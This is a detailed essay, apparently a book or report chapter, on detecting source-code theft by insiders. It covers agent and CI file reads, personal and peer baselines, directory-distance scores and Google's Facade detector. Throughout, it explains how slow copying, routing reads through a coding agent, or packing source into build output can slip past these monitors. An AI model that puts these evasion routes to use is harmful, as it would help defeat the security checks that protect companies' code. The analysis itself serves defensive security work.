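Programs can have their own baselines. A nightly build reads nearly the same files every night, so a request for an unrelated directory stands out. Agents are less predictable, but their behavior still follows patterns. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analyzed 143,209 records of agents working on programming tasks. Summaries of behavior, such as the share of actions spent reading or testing, were enough to identify the correct agent setup out of 111 about 85% of the time, compared with less than 1% by guessing. The setups had not all worked on the same mix of tasks, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

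The same study suggests that a company would have to rebuild these baselines often. Total actions per task fell from 24.4 with GPT-5.4 to 12.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Claude Opus 4.8, raising the reasoning setting from low to very high increased the average from 31 actions to 54, and much of the increase came from exploring and reading code. A software update or a changed setting could therefore look like a company-wide change in behavior.

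Slow copying is hard to find this way. An engineer who asks for a dozen extra files a day stays well within the normal variation between sessions, and if the agent's baseline covers many engineers, the extra files make up a tiny part of it.

#### Checks on what leaves

The last remedy is to monitor where a program's results go, rather than how much it reads. A CI job may read 200,000 files and produce a test report, but the engineer who receives the report hasn't obtained the code. The company can limit where build machines send data and log who downloads their output.

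The weak point is that engineers can often edit the build instructions, so an insider could add a step that packs the source files into the finished product and then download it. The repository's log would look the same as on any other day, so only a check on the product would catch this. It would probably detect a complete copy of the source, since the product would suddenly be much larger. It might miss a few files added to each build, especially in products that legitimately include some source code for debugging.

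Code can also leave a cloud agent's environment in a less obvious way, through the session transcript. The session logs that Richards and colleagues collected contain the result of every tool call, and when an agent opens a file, the result is usually the file's contents. An engineer who can read the transcript can therefore copy that code even if no file leaves the environment. A company that relies on output checks has to check transcripts too. These checks come too late for an agent running on the engineer's laptop, because the code is already on the laptop.

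### Agents on the engineer's own machine

Until 2026, the largest gap in GitHub's records was the activity of agents on people's own machines. The ordinary audit log covers agent activity on the GitHub website but leaves out what people send to Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, from their own machines. GitHub says some companies wrote their own software to capture these events. In July 2026, GitHub began offering a stream of prompts, responses and tool calls from Copilot in popular code editors. *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes the stream as a way to manage AI use across a company. A company can send the stream to the system where it collects its security logs. UEBA products that read from that system could then score an agent separately from the person using it, but only if the company configures them to.

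If an agent opens files in a local clone, the Git log doesn't record the reads, but the tool calls in the stream may include the file names. A team could extract those names and add them to the engineer's record, which would partly fill the gap.

The stream has several limits. It is available only to certain business customers, such as those whose employees use company-managed accounts, according to GitHub's *Monitor agentic activity*. GitHub shortens very long records to keep each one under a megabyte, so some file names may be missing. The stream covers requests to Copilot's service but not to other companies' agents, and in JetBrains' survey, more developers used Claude Code at work (39%) than Copilot (21%). It also doesn't record when an engineer opens a file in the clone without using an agent.

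### One day's reads, counted three ways

Suppose a company uses a virtual file system and logs every read. In one day, an engineer opens 40 files by hand, an agent working for the engineer reads 3,000, and CI reads 200,000 while testing the engineer's changes. If the engineer also copied a dozen more files by hand, how much those files stood out would depend on which reads the company counts as the engineer's.

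| Reads counted as the engineer's | Normal total for the day | Increase from 12 copied files |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 40 | 30% |
| By hand and by agent | 3,040 | 0.4% |
| By hand, by agent and by CI | 203,040 | 0.006% |

The combined totals also hide sudden thefts. If the engineer uses the agent every other day, the combined daily count alternates between 40 and 3,040 files, with an average of 1,540. On a day without the agent, the engineer could copy 1,000 extra files by hand, and the total of 1,040 would still be below average.

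Counting only the files the engineer reads manually solves this, but it makes the baseline easy to evade. The engineer can have the agent open the dozen files, which leaves the manual count at 40.

The company can avoid this problem by comparing the 40 files with the engineer's usual reading by hand, and keeping a separate record that lists once each file the engineer has obtained by any route. The 200,000 CI reads might be 50 test runs that each read the same 4,000 files, and none of these belong in the engineer's record unless the contents reached the engineer. The agent's 3,000 reads might cover 900 different files, including 100 that the engineer had never obtained. If the 40 files opened by hand include another 20 new ones, the record grows by 120 files that day.

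A dozen copied files would raise the 120 to 132, whether the engineer opened them by hand or through the agent. This 10% increase is far more noticeable than 0.4% but still within an ordinary day's variation. Over 250 working days, the engineer would obtain about 33,000 new files, including all 3,000 from the target system. The total would probably not attract attention, but the record also includes each file's name, so the company can calculate the engineer's coverage, which is the share of the target system the engineer has obtained.

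## Scoring an engineer's reading against their own history

A company that records which files each engineer has obtained can compare a month's reading with everything that engineer read before. The simplest comparison counts the files that are new to the engineer. A more complex one also measures how far those files are from the engineer's usual part of the code.

Gates and colleagues tested both on their commercial repository, which held about 512,000 files in 133,000 directories. Its software logged each file that a user checked out, which a Git server doesn't do. The logs covered twelve periods. The first gave each of the roughly 2,000 users an initial history, the next ten served as training data, and the researchers used the last to test whether the scores could pick out simulated thefts.

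### Counting files

Most earlier research counted how many different files a person read. This works poorly because the number one person reads for legitimate work can vary tenfold or more between periods, enough to hide 500 stolen files.

Differences between people are just as large. *10 Years Later* (Stolee, Welp and colleagues, 2025) analyzed how more than 100,000 people used Google's code-search tool. In 2023, the median user made about three searches per workday, but the mean was seven because a minority searched far more. A quarter of users made less than one search every three days, and another quarter more than nine a day. The heaviest user averaged 1,258 a day, or one every 23 seconds over eight hours, which looks more like a script than a person. Searches are not file reads, and some of the light users were not developers, but no single limit could suit a group this varied.

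The *new-file count* is the number of files a person reads in a period that they had not read before. Of the 600 files the average user read in the test period, about 300 were new. Leaving out repeats therefore halves the number of legitimate reads but still counts every stolen file. If the average user steals 500 files, the total rises from 600 to 1,100, less than double, while the new-file count rises from 300 to 800, more than two and a half times its usual level.

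Gates and colleagues found that this simple count generally did well, partly because the users in their study often returned to the same files. The researchers expected repeat reading to be a weaker signal for material such as medical records, because even honest users mostly open records they haven't seen before.

### How far a file is from familiar code

A file in the next directory adds as much to the new-file count as one from another division of the company. To distinguish between them, the researchers scored each pair of files from 0 (the same file) to 1 (no apparent connection).

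The main method uses the directory tree. Suppose an engineer opens `train/opt/adam/step.c`, which is four steps below the root, the top of the tree. The method compares it with a file the engineer read earlier by finding their *lowest common ancestor*, the first directory above `step.c` that contains both files. For another file in `adam`, the ancestor is `adam` itself, one step up, and for a file in `train/opt/sgd` it is `opt`, two steps up.

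The plain version of the score divides the steps up to the common ancestor by the steps up to the root. The logarithmic version adds one to each number and takes logarithms before dividing:

score = log(steps to common ancestor + 1) / log(steps to root + 1)

For the file in the same directory, this is log 2 / log 5, or 0.43. For the file in `train/opt/sgd`, it is log 3 / log 5, or 0.68.

| File read earlier | Steps up from `step.c` | Plain score | Logarithmic score |
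|---|---|---|---|
| `step.c` itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another file in `train/opt/adam` | 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| A file in `train/opt/sgd` | 2 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| A file elsewhere in `train` | 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| A file that shares only the root | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The logarithm reduces the plain score's bias against files near the root. The file `train/README` is two steps down, so its plain score against a neighbor in its own directory is 0.5, while `step.c` scores 0.25 against its neighbor. With logarithms, the scores are closer together, at 0.63 and 0.43.

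The researchers also tried counting the steps from both files to the common ancestor and dividing by the sum of their depths. This can exaggerate the distance when one file is deeply nested. If the engineer had earlier read a file in `train/opt/adam/tests/data`, the score for `step.c` would be (1 + 3) / (4 + 6), or 0.4, although both files belong to the same small component. The plain score would still be 0.25.

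Related files are sometimes far apart in the tree, for example when a company keeps documentation separate from code. Another score therefore ignores paths and compares the files' readers. It divides the number of people who have read both files by the number who have read at least one, then subtracts the result from 1. If eight people have read `step.c`, six have read its documentation and five have read both, then nine have read at least one, and the score is 1 − 5/9, or 0.44.

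### From pairs of files to a person's month

If an engineer has read 200 files, each file they open gets 200 scores, which the detector has to reduce to one. Gates and colleagues tried the minimum, the average, and the average of the *k* lowest scores, with *k* set to ten.

Suppose 20 of the 200 earlier files are in `adam` and the other 180 share only the root with it. If the engineer has not read `step.c` before, its minimum score is 0.43, and so is the average of the ten lowest. The average of all 200 is 0.94, so the file looks unfamiliar even though the engineer has already read 20 others in its directory. Averaging over the whole history inflates the scores of anyone who works in several directories. Averaging the ten lowest scores is a compromise between that and the minimum, which makes everything in a directory look familiar after one earlier visit.

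To choose between these methods, the researchers tested whether the files people actually read had lower scores than files picked at random from the repository. The minimum combined with the logarithmic path score was among the best, and the average over the whole history did poorly. They also scored a period of reading, with the user's name removed, against every user's history. The lowest score usually helped to identify the right person, so engineers' reading habits are fairly distinctive. The researchers used the minimum with the logarithmic path score to measure distance in the theft tests.

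The last step combines the scores of all the files an engineer read in the period. The sum increases with every unfamiliar file. The average is the sum divided by the number of different files, so it measures how unfamiliar the files were, regardless of how many the engineer read.

The table below applies both of them to some invented months. It assumes that a file scores 0 if the engineer has read it before, 0.43 if it is new but next to familiar files, and 1 if it is from an unrelated system.

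| Month | Different files | New files | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest month | 600 | 300 | 129 | 0.22 |
| Honest month, ten times as busy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,290 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary month plus 500 stolen files from an unrelated system | 1,100 | 800 | 629 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary month plus 5,000 stolen files from an unrelated system | 5,600 | 5,300 | 5,129 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary month plus 250 stolen files from the engineer's own system | 850 | 550 | 237 | 0.28 |

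The theft of 500 files has a lower sum than the busy honest month but a much higher average. The theft of 5,000 files stands out by either measure. The slow copier in the last row has a much lower sum than the busy month and an average only slightly above the honest one.

#### Using everyone's histories

Gates and colleagues also scored each person's reading against every other user's history, which gave each person about 2,000 average scores per period. A billing engineer would score low against the histories of other billing engineers and high against those of people who work on graphics.

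The researchers averaged each person's rows from the training periods to get a usual pattern, then measured how far the latest row was from it. If an engineer opened unfamiliar billing files that colleagues read all the time, their latest row would hardly move from that pattern. Unlike comparison with a peer group, this method doesn't require anyone to decide whose reading is relevant. It works less well for people who alternate between two jobs, because the average may not describe either one.

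Distance alone doesn't show how much someone took, so the researchers also multiplied it by the number of new files. A person scores high by reading many new files that don't fit their usual pattern.

### The simulated thefts

To simulate a theft, the researchers picked a directory at random and added every file under it to a user's reading in the last period. They used ten directories with 500 to 1,000 files, twelve with 1,000 to 2,500, and two with more than 5,000.

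The average score did best on the smallest thefts. The sum did better as the thefts grew, which fits the pattern in the invented months. The combined measure did well on the smallest thefts and best in both larger groups, although a group of two directories is weak evidence for ranking the measures.

The researchers then repeated the thefts with the "patient" attacker, who prepares their own history in advance. This weakened the scores that relied only on the thief's own history, though the sum weakened less than the average because the stolen files still added to it. Comparison with all users' histories still worked well, because a thief can't change the records of 2,000 other people.

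In this harder test, the combined measure detected about 80% of thefts of 1,000 to 2,500 files, with a false positive rate of 2.5%. The new-file count alone detected the same share, but with a false positive rate just under 5%. Even the lower rate still flags about 50 honest people among 2,000 users in each period, and Gates and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too many for some organizations to investigate.

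The thefts were also easier to detect than some real ones would be. A directory picked at random from a large repository usually has little to do with a user's job, so the test mostly measured how well the scores find a burst of reading outside the user's own work. An engineer who took 1,000 files from their own system in a month would have a similar new-file count but much lower distance scores.

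The 80% figure also cannot be used to estimate how often these methods would detect gradual copying, because even the patient attacker takes all the files in a single period. A slow copier taking 250 files a month would need four to ten months to take as many as the thieves in the middle group took in one month.

### Honest engineers whose history misleads

An engineer's history is a good baseline only while their job stays the same. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, cites changing habits as one reason insider-threat models are hard to run in large organizations. Analysts who know the organization have to keep adjusting the models, which still produce far more false alarms than people can review. For source code, four ordinary situations cause much of the trouble.

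#### New hires

A new engineer has no history, so every file is new and gets the maximum score of 1. A new hire who reads 600 files in the first month has twice the average user's new-file count and an average score of 1, higher than any thief's in the table of invented months. A company with 1,000 engineers that replaces a tenth of them each year has about eight new hires a month. At a false positive rate of 2.5%, the system would flag about 25 honest people a month, and new hires could make up a third of them.

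The usual remedy is to wait until a newcomer has built up enough history. Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, describe a login-monitoring system that compares newcomers with others in the same role and holds back alerts about unfamiliar activity until it has enough history on them. They do not claim that it detects attacks better than existing methods, and in a trial on real login data with simulated intruders, its detector did slightly worse than two simple baselines. Their approach to newcomers is sensible, but it gives a new engineer who intends to copy code a period with less scrutiny. The heavy reading of the first few months also becomes part of the engineer's history. If a detector compares later months with an average that includes those early ones, an extra 250 files may look like a return to normal.

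#### Team changes

When an engineer moves from billing to video, nearly all the files they need to read share only the root directory with the files they read before. If 500 of the 600 files they read that month are new to them and come from the video system, their average score is 0.83, well above the 0.57 of the engineer who stole 500 files on top of an ordinary month's work.

Team changes are common in large companies. Henderson (2017), in *Software Engineering at Google*, writes that engineers in good standing could transfer after 12 months in a position, and that Google encouraged them to. Reorganizations were also fairly frequent. If the average engineer changed teams every three years, a company with 1,000 engineers would have about 28 moves a month, more than the 25 honest people it would expect to flag.

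A personal baseline also scores the old team's code too low. After the move, the engineer has little reason to keep reading billing files, and someone who did so every week should be asked why. But those files get low scores because they are close to the engineer's history, while the video files needed for the new job get high ones. The company can correct this by using its staff records to start a new history on the date of the move. Kantchelian and colleagues avoid the problem in Facade by using current information about a person's role and coworkers.

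#### On-call debugging

On-call engineers may have to trace a failure in a live system into code they have never seen. In *How Developers Search for Code*, Sadowski, Stolee and Elbaum surveyed 27 Google developers as they began to search the company's code. The developers described the code as unfamiliar in 37% of their responses, both overall and when they were investigating a problem. In the larger and more recent survey by Stolee and colleagues, 17% of respondents planned to use what they found to diagnose or fix a bug or a production problem.

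An engineer who reads 100 unfamiliar files during a week on call, in an otherwise ordinary month, finishes with a sum of 229 and an average of 0.33, close to the slow copier's 237 and 0.28. Neither measure reliably separates an engineer doing emergency repairs from one who is stealing source code.

Scoring each day separately would make an on-call engineer stand out even more than a gradual copier, because the engineer's reading is concentrated in a few days while the copier's is spread out. The on-call schedule can explain one week of unusual reading, but it is less useful when an engineer does emergency work full time. Henderson describes six-month assignments in site reliability engineering, the group that keeps Google's live systems running. An engineer on such an assignment could read code from many teams throughout.

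#### Large refactors

A refactor changes how code is organized without changing what it does. An engineer who replaces a function that hundreds of programs use has to find and read every place that calls it. Reading 400 files in unrelated directories would raise an ordinary month's average to 0.53, nearly as high as stealing 500 files would raise it.

Some engineers do this kind of work all year. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes three developers who carried out 39 migrations (large internal changes to existing software) in twelve months. They submitted 595 code changes containing 93,574 edits, about 31,000 per developer. A language model generated 69% of the edits. The number of edits doesn't measure how many files the developers read, but *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) counts finding the places to change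 as part of the work. That search can cover much more code than the edits.

Reorganizing directories causes a different problem. If a team moves `train/opt` to `core/math/opt`, the files there that an engineer hasn't read yet will share only the root with that engineer's history, even if the engineer has worked on that code for years. Gates and colleagues assumed that files stayed in place, because moves were very rare in their logs. A company that moves code more often has to update the paths in everyone's history as well as in the current log.

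Rewrites are harder to correct for because the files really are new. Henderson writes that Google rewrote most of its software every few years. The maintainers of a rewritten system may need to read all of it again, which would raise their new-file counts just as copying it would.

### Copying that becomes part of the history

In all four situations, a personal baseline makes honest work look suspicious. With gradual accumulation, it also makes theft look more normal over time.

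Suppose an engineer who usually reads 300 new files a month starts copying 250 more, and the detector compares each month with the average of the previous six. The first month's 550 is 1.83 times the baseline. By the fourth month, the baseline has risen to 425 and the ratio has fallen to 1.29. By the seventh, the baseline is 550 and the copying no longer registers. The engineer has taken 1,500 files by then and has another 1,500 left to copy.

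Distance scores fall even sooner when the stolen files come from outside the engineer's job. In the first month, 250 files from an unrelated system would raise the average score from 0.22 to 0.45. Those files then become part of the history, so later files from the same directories score 0.43 each instead of 1, and the monthly average falls to about 0.28. From then on, the scores can't distinguish this engineer from one who is copying files from the system they work on.

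Some commercial products use much shorter histories. According to Microsoft's reference page for UEBA in Sentinel, its security-monitoring product, the software compares bursts of activity with a baseline of only seven days. This is a reasonable way to find sudden theft, but if an engineer copied about 60 files every week, the copying would soon be part of that baseline. Sentinel looks back 180 days to decide whether a user is accessing a resource for the first time. If a company used the same window to count new files, a file that an engineer last read seven months ago would count as new again, and honest rereading would inflate the total. The new-file count needs a much longer history, preferably the engineer's whole time at the company.

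Ghantasala and colleagues keep flagged events out of the baseline so that an attack doesn't change what counts as normal. This protects against theft that the detector flags, but a slow copier's reads may never cause an alert and would then enter the baseline.

Freezing the baseline would prevent this. If the detector kept comparing the engineer's monthly count with the 300 new files a month from before the copying began, the ratio would stay at 1.83 for the whole year. But the security team doesn't know when the copying began, or whether it has, so it would have to freeze everyone's baseline. Honest engineers whose work had changed would then look unusual every month too.

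## Comparing an engineer with the people they work with

An engineer's own history stops working as a baseline once it includes the copying. Colleagues' histories still work because one engineer's copying doesn't change what other people read. If seven teammates average 300 new files a month and the copier reads 550, 250 of them to copy, the copier's total is 1.83 times their average in both the first month and the twelfth.

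Comparing engineers with their teammates also allows for legitimate changes that affect the whole team, such as a new project. But honest colleagues read different amounts. In a team whose members normally read between 100 and 900 new files a month, an engineer who reads 550 every month would not stand out at any point in the year.

Partly for this reason, many peer-based detectors compare what people read instead of how much. They treat an access as unusual if nobody similar to the engineer has used that file, document or site. The result depends heavily on who counts as similar.

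### Choosing the peer group

The simplest peer group is everyone with the same job title. The company already has the list, and an insider can't easily change it. However, a software company may give most of its technical staff the same title. A group of 1,000 software engineers includes people who work on billing, video and security. Together they have probably read nearly all the company's code, so no file looks unusual for any of them.

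Reporting lines give smaller groups, such as people who share a manager. In *A Graph Embedding Approach to User Behavior Anomaly Detection*, Modell, Larson and colleagues (2022) used Microsoft's reporting structure to check a detector they had built for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing software. They counted an access as an "organizational anomaly" if nobody else in that person's part of the company had used the site before. With 42,643 users and 29,279 sites, this happened 20,018 times in 28 days, or about 715 times a day. Nearly all of these were presumably people doing ordinary work with other departments. There would probably be even more for source code, given how much Google's engineers read outside their own product areas.

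Code review, in which one engineer checks another's change before it enters the codebase, shows who works together better than the organization chart does. It can reveal new collaborations that the chart doesn't show. It provides little information about people who read code but rarely change it, such as managers and some researchers.

#### Groups based on similar access

A company can also form groups from the access log itself, without any staff data. Chen and Malin proposed this in *Detection of Anomalous Insiders in Collaborative Environments via Relational Analysis of Access Logs* (2011). They linked users who had opened the same records, such as patients' medical files, and made the link stronger the more records two users had in common. They then looked for communities in the network and compared each user with their nearest neighbors. Someone whose access didn't resemble any community's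 would stand out.

The SharePoint detector uses a similar idea. Modell and colleagues started with a table of which users had visited which sites, reduced each user's row to 12 numbers, and scaled the numbers to reflect which sites a person used but not how active they were. Users with similar patterns end up close together. When someone opens a site, the score is the distance from that person to the most similar person who has used it before. A site they have already used scores zero. A score of about 1.4 means that even the most similar previous user has almost nothing in common with them.

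About 82% of the nearly six million accesses scored zero. Flagging every access above 0.75 would have produced 19,368 alerts, close to the number of organizational anomalies, and those anomalies typically had high scores. This suggests that the detector's scores mostly match the organization chart. The researchers had no known thefts to look for, so they could not directly test whether the detector finds theft.

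The method would be bad at detecting slow copying from a single repository. If the company scores access by repository, the first of 3,000 copied files might get a high score, but the rest would score zero. Scoring by file avoids this, but one colleague who has opened a file out of curiosity makes it look normal for the whole team. Modell and colleagues suggest using the distance to the *k*th most similar user instead, so that one colleague's unusual access has less effect.

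Another problem with grouping people by what they read is that the copier's own reading affects who their peers are. One common measure of similarity divides the number of files two people have both read by the square root of the product of their individual totals. Suppose a billing engineer has read the same 2,000 billing files as a teammate and starts copying the video team's 3,000-file system. The table compares this engineer with the billing teammate and with a video engineer who has read all 3,000 video files.

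| Video files copied | Similarity to billing teammate | Similarity to video engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| 3,000 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

By the end of the year, the detector would classify the copier as a member of the video team, so reading the video files would look normal.

#### Groups based on changes to code

The company can prevent this drift by grouping people by the code they change. Moriano, Pendleton and colleagues (2017) did this in *Insider Threat Event Detection in User-System Interactions*, using 22 years of version-control records from a large software company. The records covered 10,253 engineers and 1,729 software components. They linked engineers who had worked on the same component, divided the network into communities, and counted the links between communities each week.

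The share of crossing links rose around the time the company announced layoffs, which the researchers regard as a period of higher insider risk. When they divided the records into half-year intervals, their method scored 85.7% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Only four layoffs fell within the test period, so that score corresponds to three intervals identified correctly and one mistake. The method also flags periods rather than individual engineers. After a layoff, a worried engineer may take on unfamiliar work for reasons unrelated to theft.

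The way the researchers formed the groups is more useful here than their result, because someone who only reads the video system's code doesn't become a contributor to it and so stays in the billing group however much they copy. But the groups need regular updates. The researchers fixed theirs at the end of 2002 and used them until 2014, by which time many of the engineers had probably changed teams.

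Even with good groups, a slow change is harder to notice than a sudden one. Moriano and colleagues warn that an employee who becomes malicious gradually may train the model to accept the new behavior, although the employee can't control what everyone else does. MITRE's *Network Traffic Community Deviation*, an entry in a public catalog of security techniques, describes a similar problem with groups of computers. Attackers who move "low and slow" may not differ enough from normal to trigger an alert, and networks that change a lot may produce false alarms.

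### Engineers with few peers or wide duties

Peer groups work best for engineers on medium-sized teams who mostly read their own team's code. They work less well for security, build and reliability engineers, who often read other teams' code. A security engineer may review a payment system one week and a video player the next. Build engineers maintain the tools that every team uses to compile its code, and reliability engineers trace failures to whichever system caused them.

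The invented figures below compare an honest build engineer with a billing engineer who is copying the billing system. They give the share of each person's new files that someone in the peer group had already read.

| Peer group | Honest build engineer | Billing engineer copying the billing system |
|---|---|---|
| Same job title | 98% | 100% |
| Same manager | 20% | 95% |
| Code-review partners | 90% | 97% |
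| People with similar access | 35% | 96% |

None of these ways of grouping engineers makes the thief look more suspicious than the build engineer. Grouping by job title makes both look normal. If the company groups engineers by manager or by similar access, it will keep investigating the build engineer, who regularly opens files that no close colleague has needed. Grouping by code-review partners solves that problem because a build engineer exchanges reviews with people across the company. But for the same reason, the build engineer could copy almost any team's system without the access looking unusual.

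Very small groups also give unreliable averages. Suppose a reliability engineer has three peers, who read 200, 300 and 400 new files last month. The average is 300 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 100. If honest counts follow a bell curve, another honest engineer has about a one in twelve chance of reading 550 or more. With thirty peers and the same average and spread, the chance would be about one in a hundred, because more peers give a more precise estimate of what is normal.

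A company could pool its specialists across offices, or use assigned tickets to explain some of their reading. It could also combine several kinds of peers, as Google does. Exempting specialists altogether would be risky, since people with wide duties are often in the best position to collect a complete system.

### How Facade describes people and resources

Facade, Google's insider-threat detector, compares a description of a person with a description of the resource they opened. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Kantchelian and colleagues explain how Google builds both descriptions.

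A person's description consists mainly of four lists of colleagues, weighted by the strength of the connection. The first contains people they have meetings with. Its weights rise with the number of shared meetings and fall with the number of participants, so a regular meeting of three counts for much more than a presentation to 200. The second contains code-review partners, weighted by how often and how recently they have reviewed each other's work. The third gives full weight to people with the same manager and half weight to those who share only their manager's manager. The fourth contains everyone in the same cost center, an accounting unit that usually corresponds to a broad area of the business. Google also includes job type and approximate length of employment, and updates the descriptions daily.

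Facade represents each resource as a list of the people who have used it before, weighted by how often they used it, with no information about its contents. If Ana has opened a document six times, Ben three times and Chloe once, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This lets Facade handle a new document without retraining, as soon as somebody has opened it.

Two neural networks then convert the descriptions into lists of numbers called *embeddings*. One network handles people, and the other handles resources, with a separate version for each type. Training adjusts the networks so that a person's embedding is close to those of the resources such a person would normally use.

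The score for an event is the *cosine distance* between the two embeddings, and higher scores are more suspicious. To calculate it, Facade multiplies the numbers in matching positions, adds the results and subtracts the total from 1. Suppose an engineer's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0). For a document from their own team with the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), the distance is 1 − (0.48 + 0.48), or 0.04. For another team's document at (0, 0.28, 0.96), it is 1 − 0.168, or about 0.83.

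Comparing engineers with several kinds of peers should help those whose reporting line is a poor guide to their work, but Kantchelian and colleagues don't report results by job. They checked that Facade doesn't flag "certain categories of employees" too often but don't name the categories, so it isn't clear how well it works for security or reliability staff.

### Training on mismatched pairs

Google doesn't have enough known insider attacks to train a model on, and future attacks may not resemble past ones. Facade therefore trains on ordinary activity and on false examples made by swapping people and resources. If Alice opened a chip design and Bob opened a payroll table, the training data contain those two real pairs and two mismatched ones, Alice with the payroll table and Bob with the chip design. The model learns to give low scores to real pairs and high scores to mismatched ones. Training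 uses ten mismatched pairs for every real one.

Some of the mismatched pairs are perfectly plausible, for example when the two people are on the same team. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that such mistakes stop mattering with enough data, because an ideal model trained this way ranks events by a quantity called *lift*:

lift = P(a,c) / (P(a) × P(c))

Here P(a) is the share of all events that involve a particular resource, P(c) is the share that come from people with a particular description, and P(a,c) is the share that involve both. Suppose a resource accounts for 1% of events and a team for 2%. If the two had nothing to do with each other, 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002, of all events would involve both. For a team that uses the resource regularly, the actual share might be 0.005:

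0.005 / (0.01 × 0.02) = 25

For an equally active team that has no use for it, the share might be 0.000002:

0.000002 / (0.01 × 0.02) = 0.01

The first team uses the resource 25 times as often as expected by chance, and the second uses it a hundredth as often as expected. Facade gives higher scores when this ratio is lower, so the second team's accesses score higher.

The model learns this ratio from how often each combination appears in the training examples. A million real pairs would include about 5,000 in which someone from the first team used the resource, while a million mismatched pairs would include 200. For the second team, the numbers would be 2 and 200. A model trained to distinguish real pairs from mismatched ones therefore does best by scoring the first combination as normal and the second as suspicious.

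The proof expresses this as a balance between two penalties. For each combination of person and resource, training looks for the score *x* that minimizes

P(a,c) × ℓ(−x) + α × P(a) × P(c) × ℓ(x)

where ℓ is a penalty that shrinks as the number in parentheses grows, and α is the weight given to mismatched pairs. The first term favors a low score for combinations that are common in real activity, and the second favors a high score for those that are common among the mismatched pairs. The best *x* always falls as lift rises. The proof assumes that the model can choose a separate score for every combination, which a real neural network can only approximate.

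Lift measures how strongly a resource and a person's job are associated, so neither a rarely used resource nor a person with an uncommon job looks suspicious for that reason alone. But lift is the same whether an engineer opens a file to fix a bug or to keep a copy.

The researchers also had to prevent the model from finding an easier way to separate the pairs. If both descriptions included the username of the person responsible for the event, the model could separate real from mismatched pairs almost perfectly by checking whether the names matched. But it would then give every real access a score of zero, including a thief's.

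### From single events to a weekly score

Facade ignores some unusual events if colleagues did something similar at about the same time. The reasoning is that when several people with similar coworkers open similar resources, they usually share a business reason, and that compromising several employees is harder than compromising one. In the published tests, one other person with similar activity was enough for Facade to ignore an event.

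For internal web requests, this filter reduced the number of false alarms needed to find the easiest attacks by a factor of more than 20. The improvement was almost twofold for database tables, and there was no noticeable change for documents. The filter could also help a careful thief. If the thief copied files from whichever system the team was working on that week, the filter could discard any high-scoring events along with everyone else's.

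Facade then calculates a score for each person from the remaining events of the past seven days. It groups similar events and adds up the highest score from each group. For example, if an engineer's ordinary week has three groups whose highest scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the engineer's score is 0.6.

| Added to the ordinary week | Weekly score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 |
| One file from an unrelated system, scoring 0.7 | 1.3 |
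| Sixty similar files from that system, each scoring 0.7 | 1.3 |
| A chip design, a payroll table and an unpublished paper, each scoring 0.7 | 2.7 |

Kantchelian and colleagues chose this method because logs are repetitive, and adding up every score would rank the busiest people highest. But the method gives someone who copies a dozen files from one system every working day about the same score as someone who opened one of those files by mistake.

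Google ranks everyone by this score each day, and reviewers investigate the people at the top but skip anyone they have checked in the past week. The score covers only seven days, so activity from earlier months does not affect it.

### The test with fifteen volunteers

To test Facade, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks pretending to be malicious insiders. Most were software engineers, and all had an interest in security. They looked for sensitive information in one of four areas: a media-sharing platform, an unreleased hardware product, AI research, or security research. Google gave them goals but no detailed plan and told them not to take anything out of the company. Investigators later attributed 980 logged events to the exercise: 258 document accesses, 36 database-table accesses and 686 internal web or service requests.

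Reviewers working down the ranking would have reached the highest-ranked attack event after checking fewer than three in every million events, which is where the 0.0003% false positive rate comes from. Google's 10 billion filtered events a year are about 27 million a day, so this rate means checking about 80 events a day. If reviewers checked one event in 10,000, they would find attacks on three of the four targets, including almost 10% of the events in the hardware attacks. But that is about 2,700 events a day, and the researchers considered continuous review of single events too expensive.

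The weekly score was more practical. With ten reviews a day, it found three or four of the fifteen volunteers. Ranking people by their highest, average or total event score required far more reviews to find as many. The paper's other false positive rate comes from the ten daily reviews, since ten people is less than 0.01% of Google's workforce.

Finding even three people among more than 100,000 with so few reviews is a strong result, but it is a recall of only 20% to 27%. With fifteen volunteers, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. Kantchelian and colleagues also write that Facade found several serious and previously unsuspected incidents in its first weeks of real use, but they don't say how many it missed.

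The volunteers' 980 events averaged 65 each, or six or seven per working day, fewer than the dozen files a day that a slow copier would take. Facade still found some of the volunteers because it responds to what people open and doesn't depend on a surge in volume. This result is more encouraging for detecting gradual copying than most published tests.

However, Google told the volunteers to look outside their normal area of work, which is what Facade measures. The volunteers also pursued broad topics, which probably led them to several kinds of resources and so raised their weekly scores. The researchers tuned the weekly score on another set of artificial attackers, made by mixing a sample of one employee's activity into another's, which also resembles a person suddenly doing someone else's job.

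Facade would have about fifty weeks in which it could detect an engineer who copied another team's system for a year, compared with two for the volunteers. The chance of detection wouldn't rise in proportion, because people's rankings were similar from one day to the next. A copier who ranks 500th in an ordinary week will probably rank near 500th the following week too.

### Applying Facade to source code

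The published test didn't include repository reads as a type of event. Volunteers in the AI research scenario could look for source code, and some of their web requests could have been to pages that display it. But Facade normally identifies a web resource by the name of the site, and it discards any resource that more than 2,000 people use in a day. It would discard Google's code browser entirely unless Google set up special handling for it, as it did for its issue tracker.

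Adding repository reads to Facade would be fairly easy. Kantchelian and colleagues have released its model code, and adding a new type of event requires only a log of who accessed which resource and when, followed by retraining. Deciding what to treat as the resource would be harder.

If each file is a resource, many files will have only one or two previous readers, so the model will have little data on them. If each repository is a resource, the copier joins its list of users after the first read, and later reads look more normal. Directories may be a reasonable compromise, but the copier would still become a familiar user of each directory after taking a few files from it. Whichever the company chooses, the weekly score would tend to count reads from the same system as little more than one event.

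#### Time to prepare

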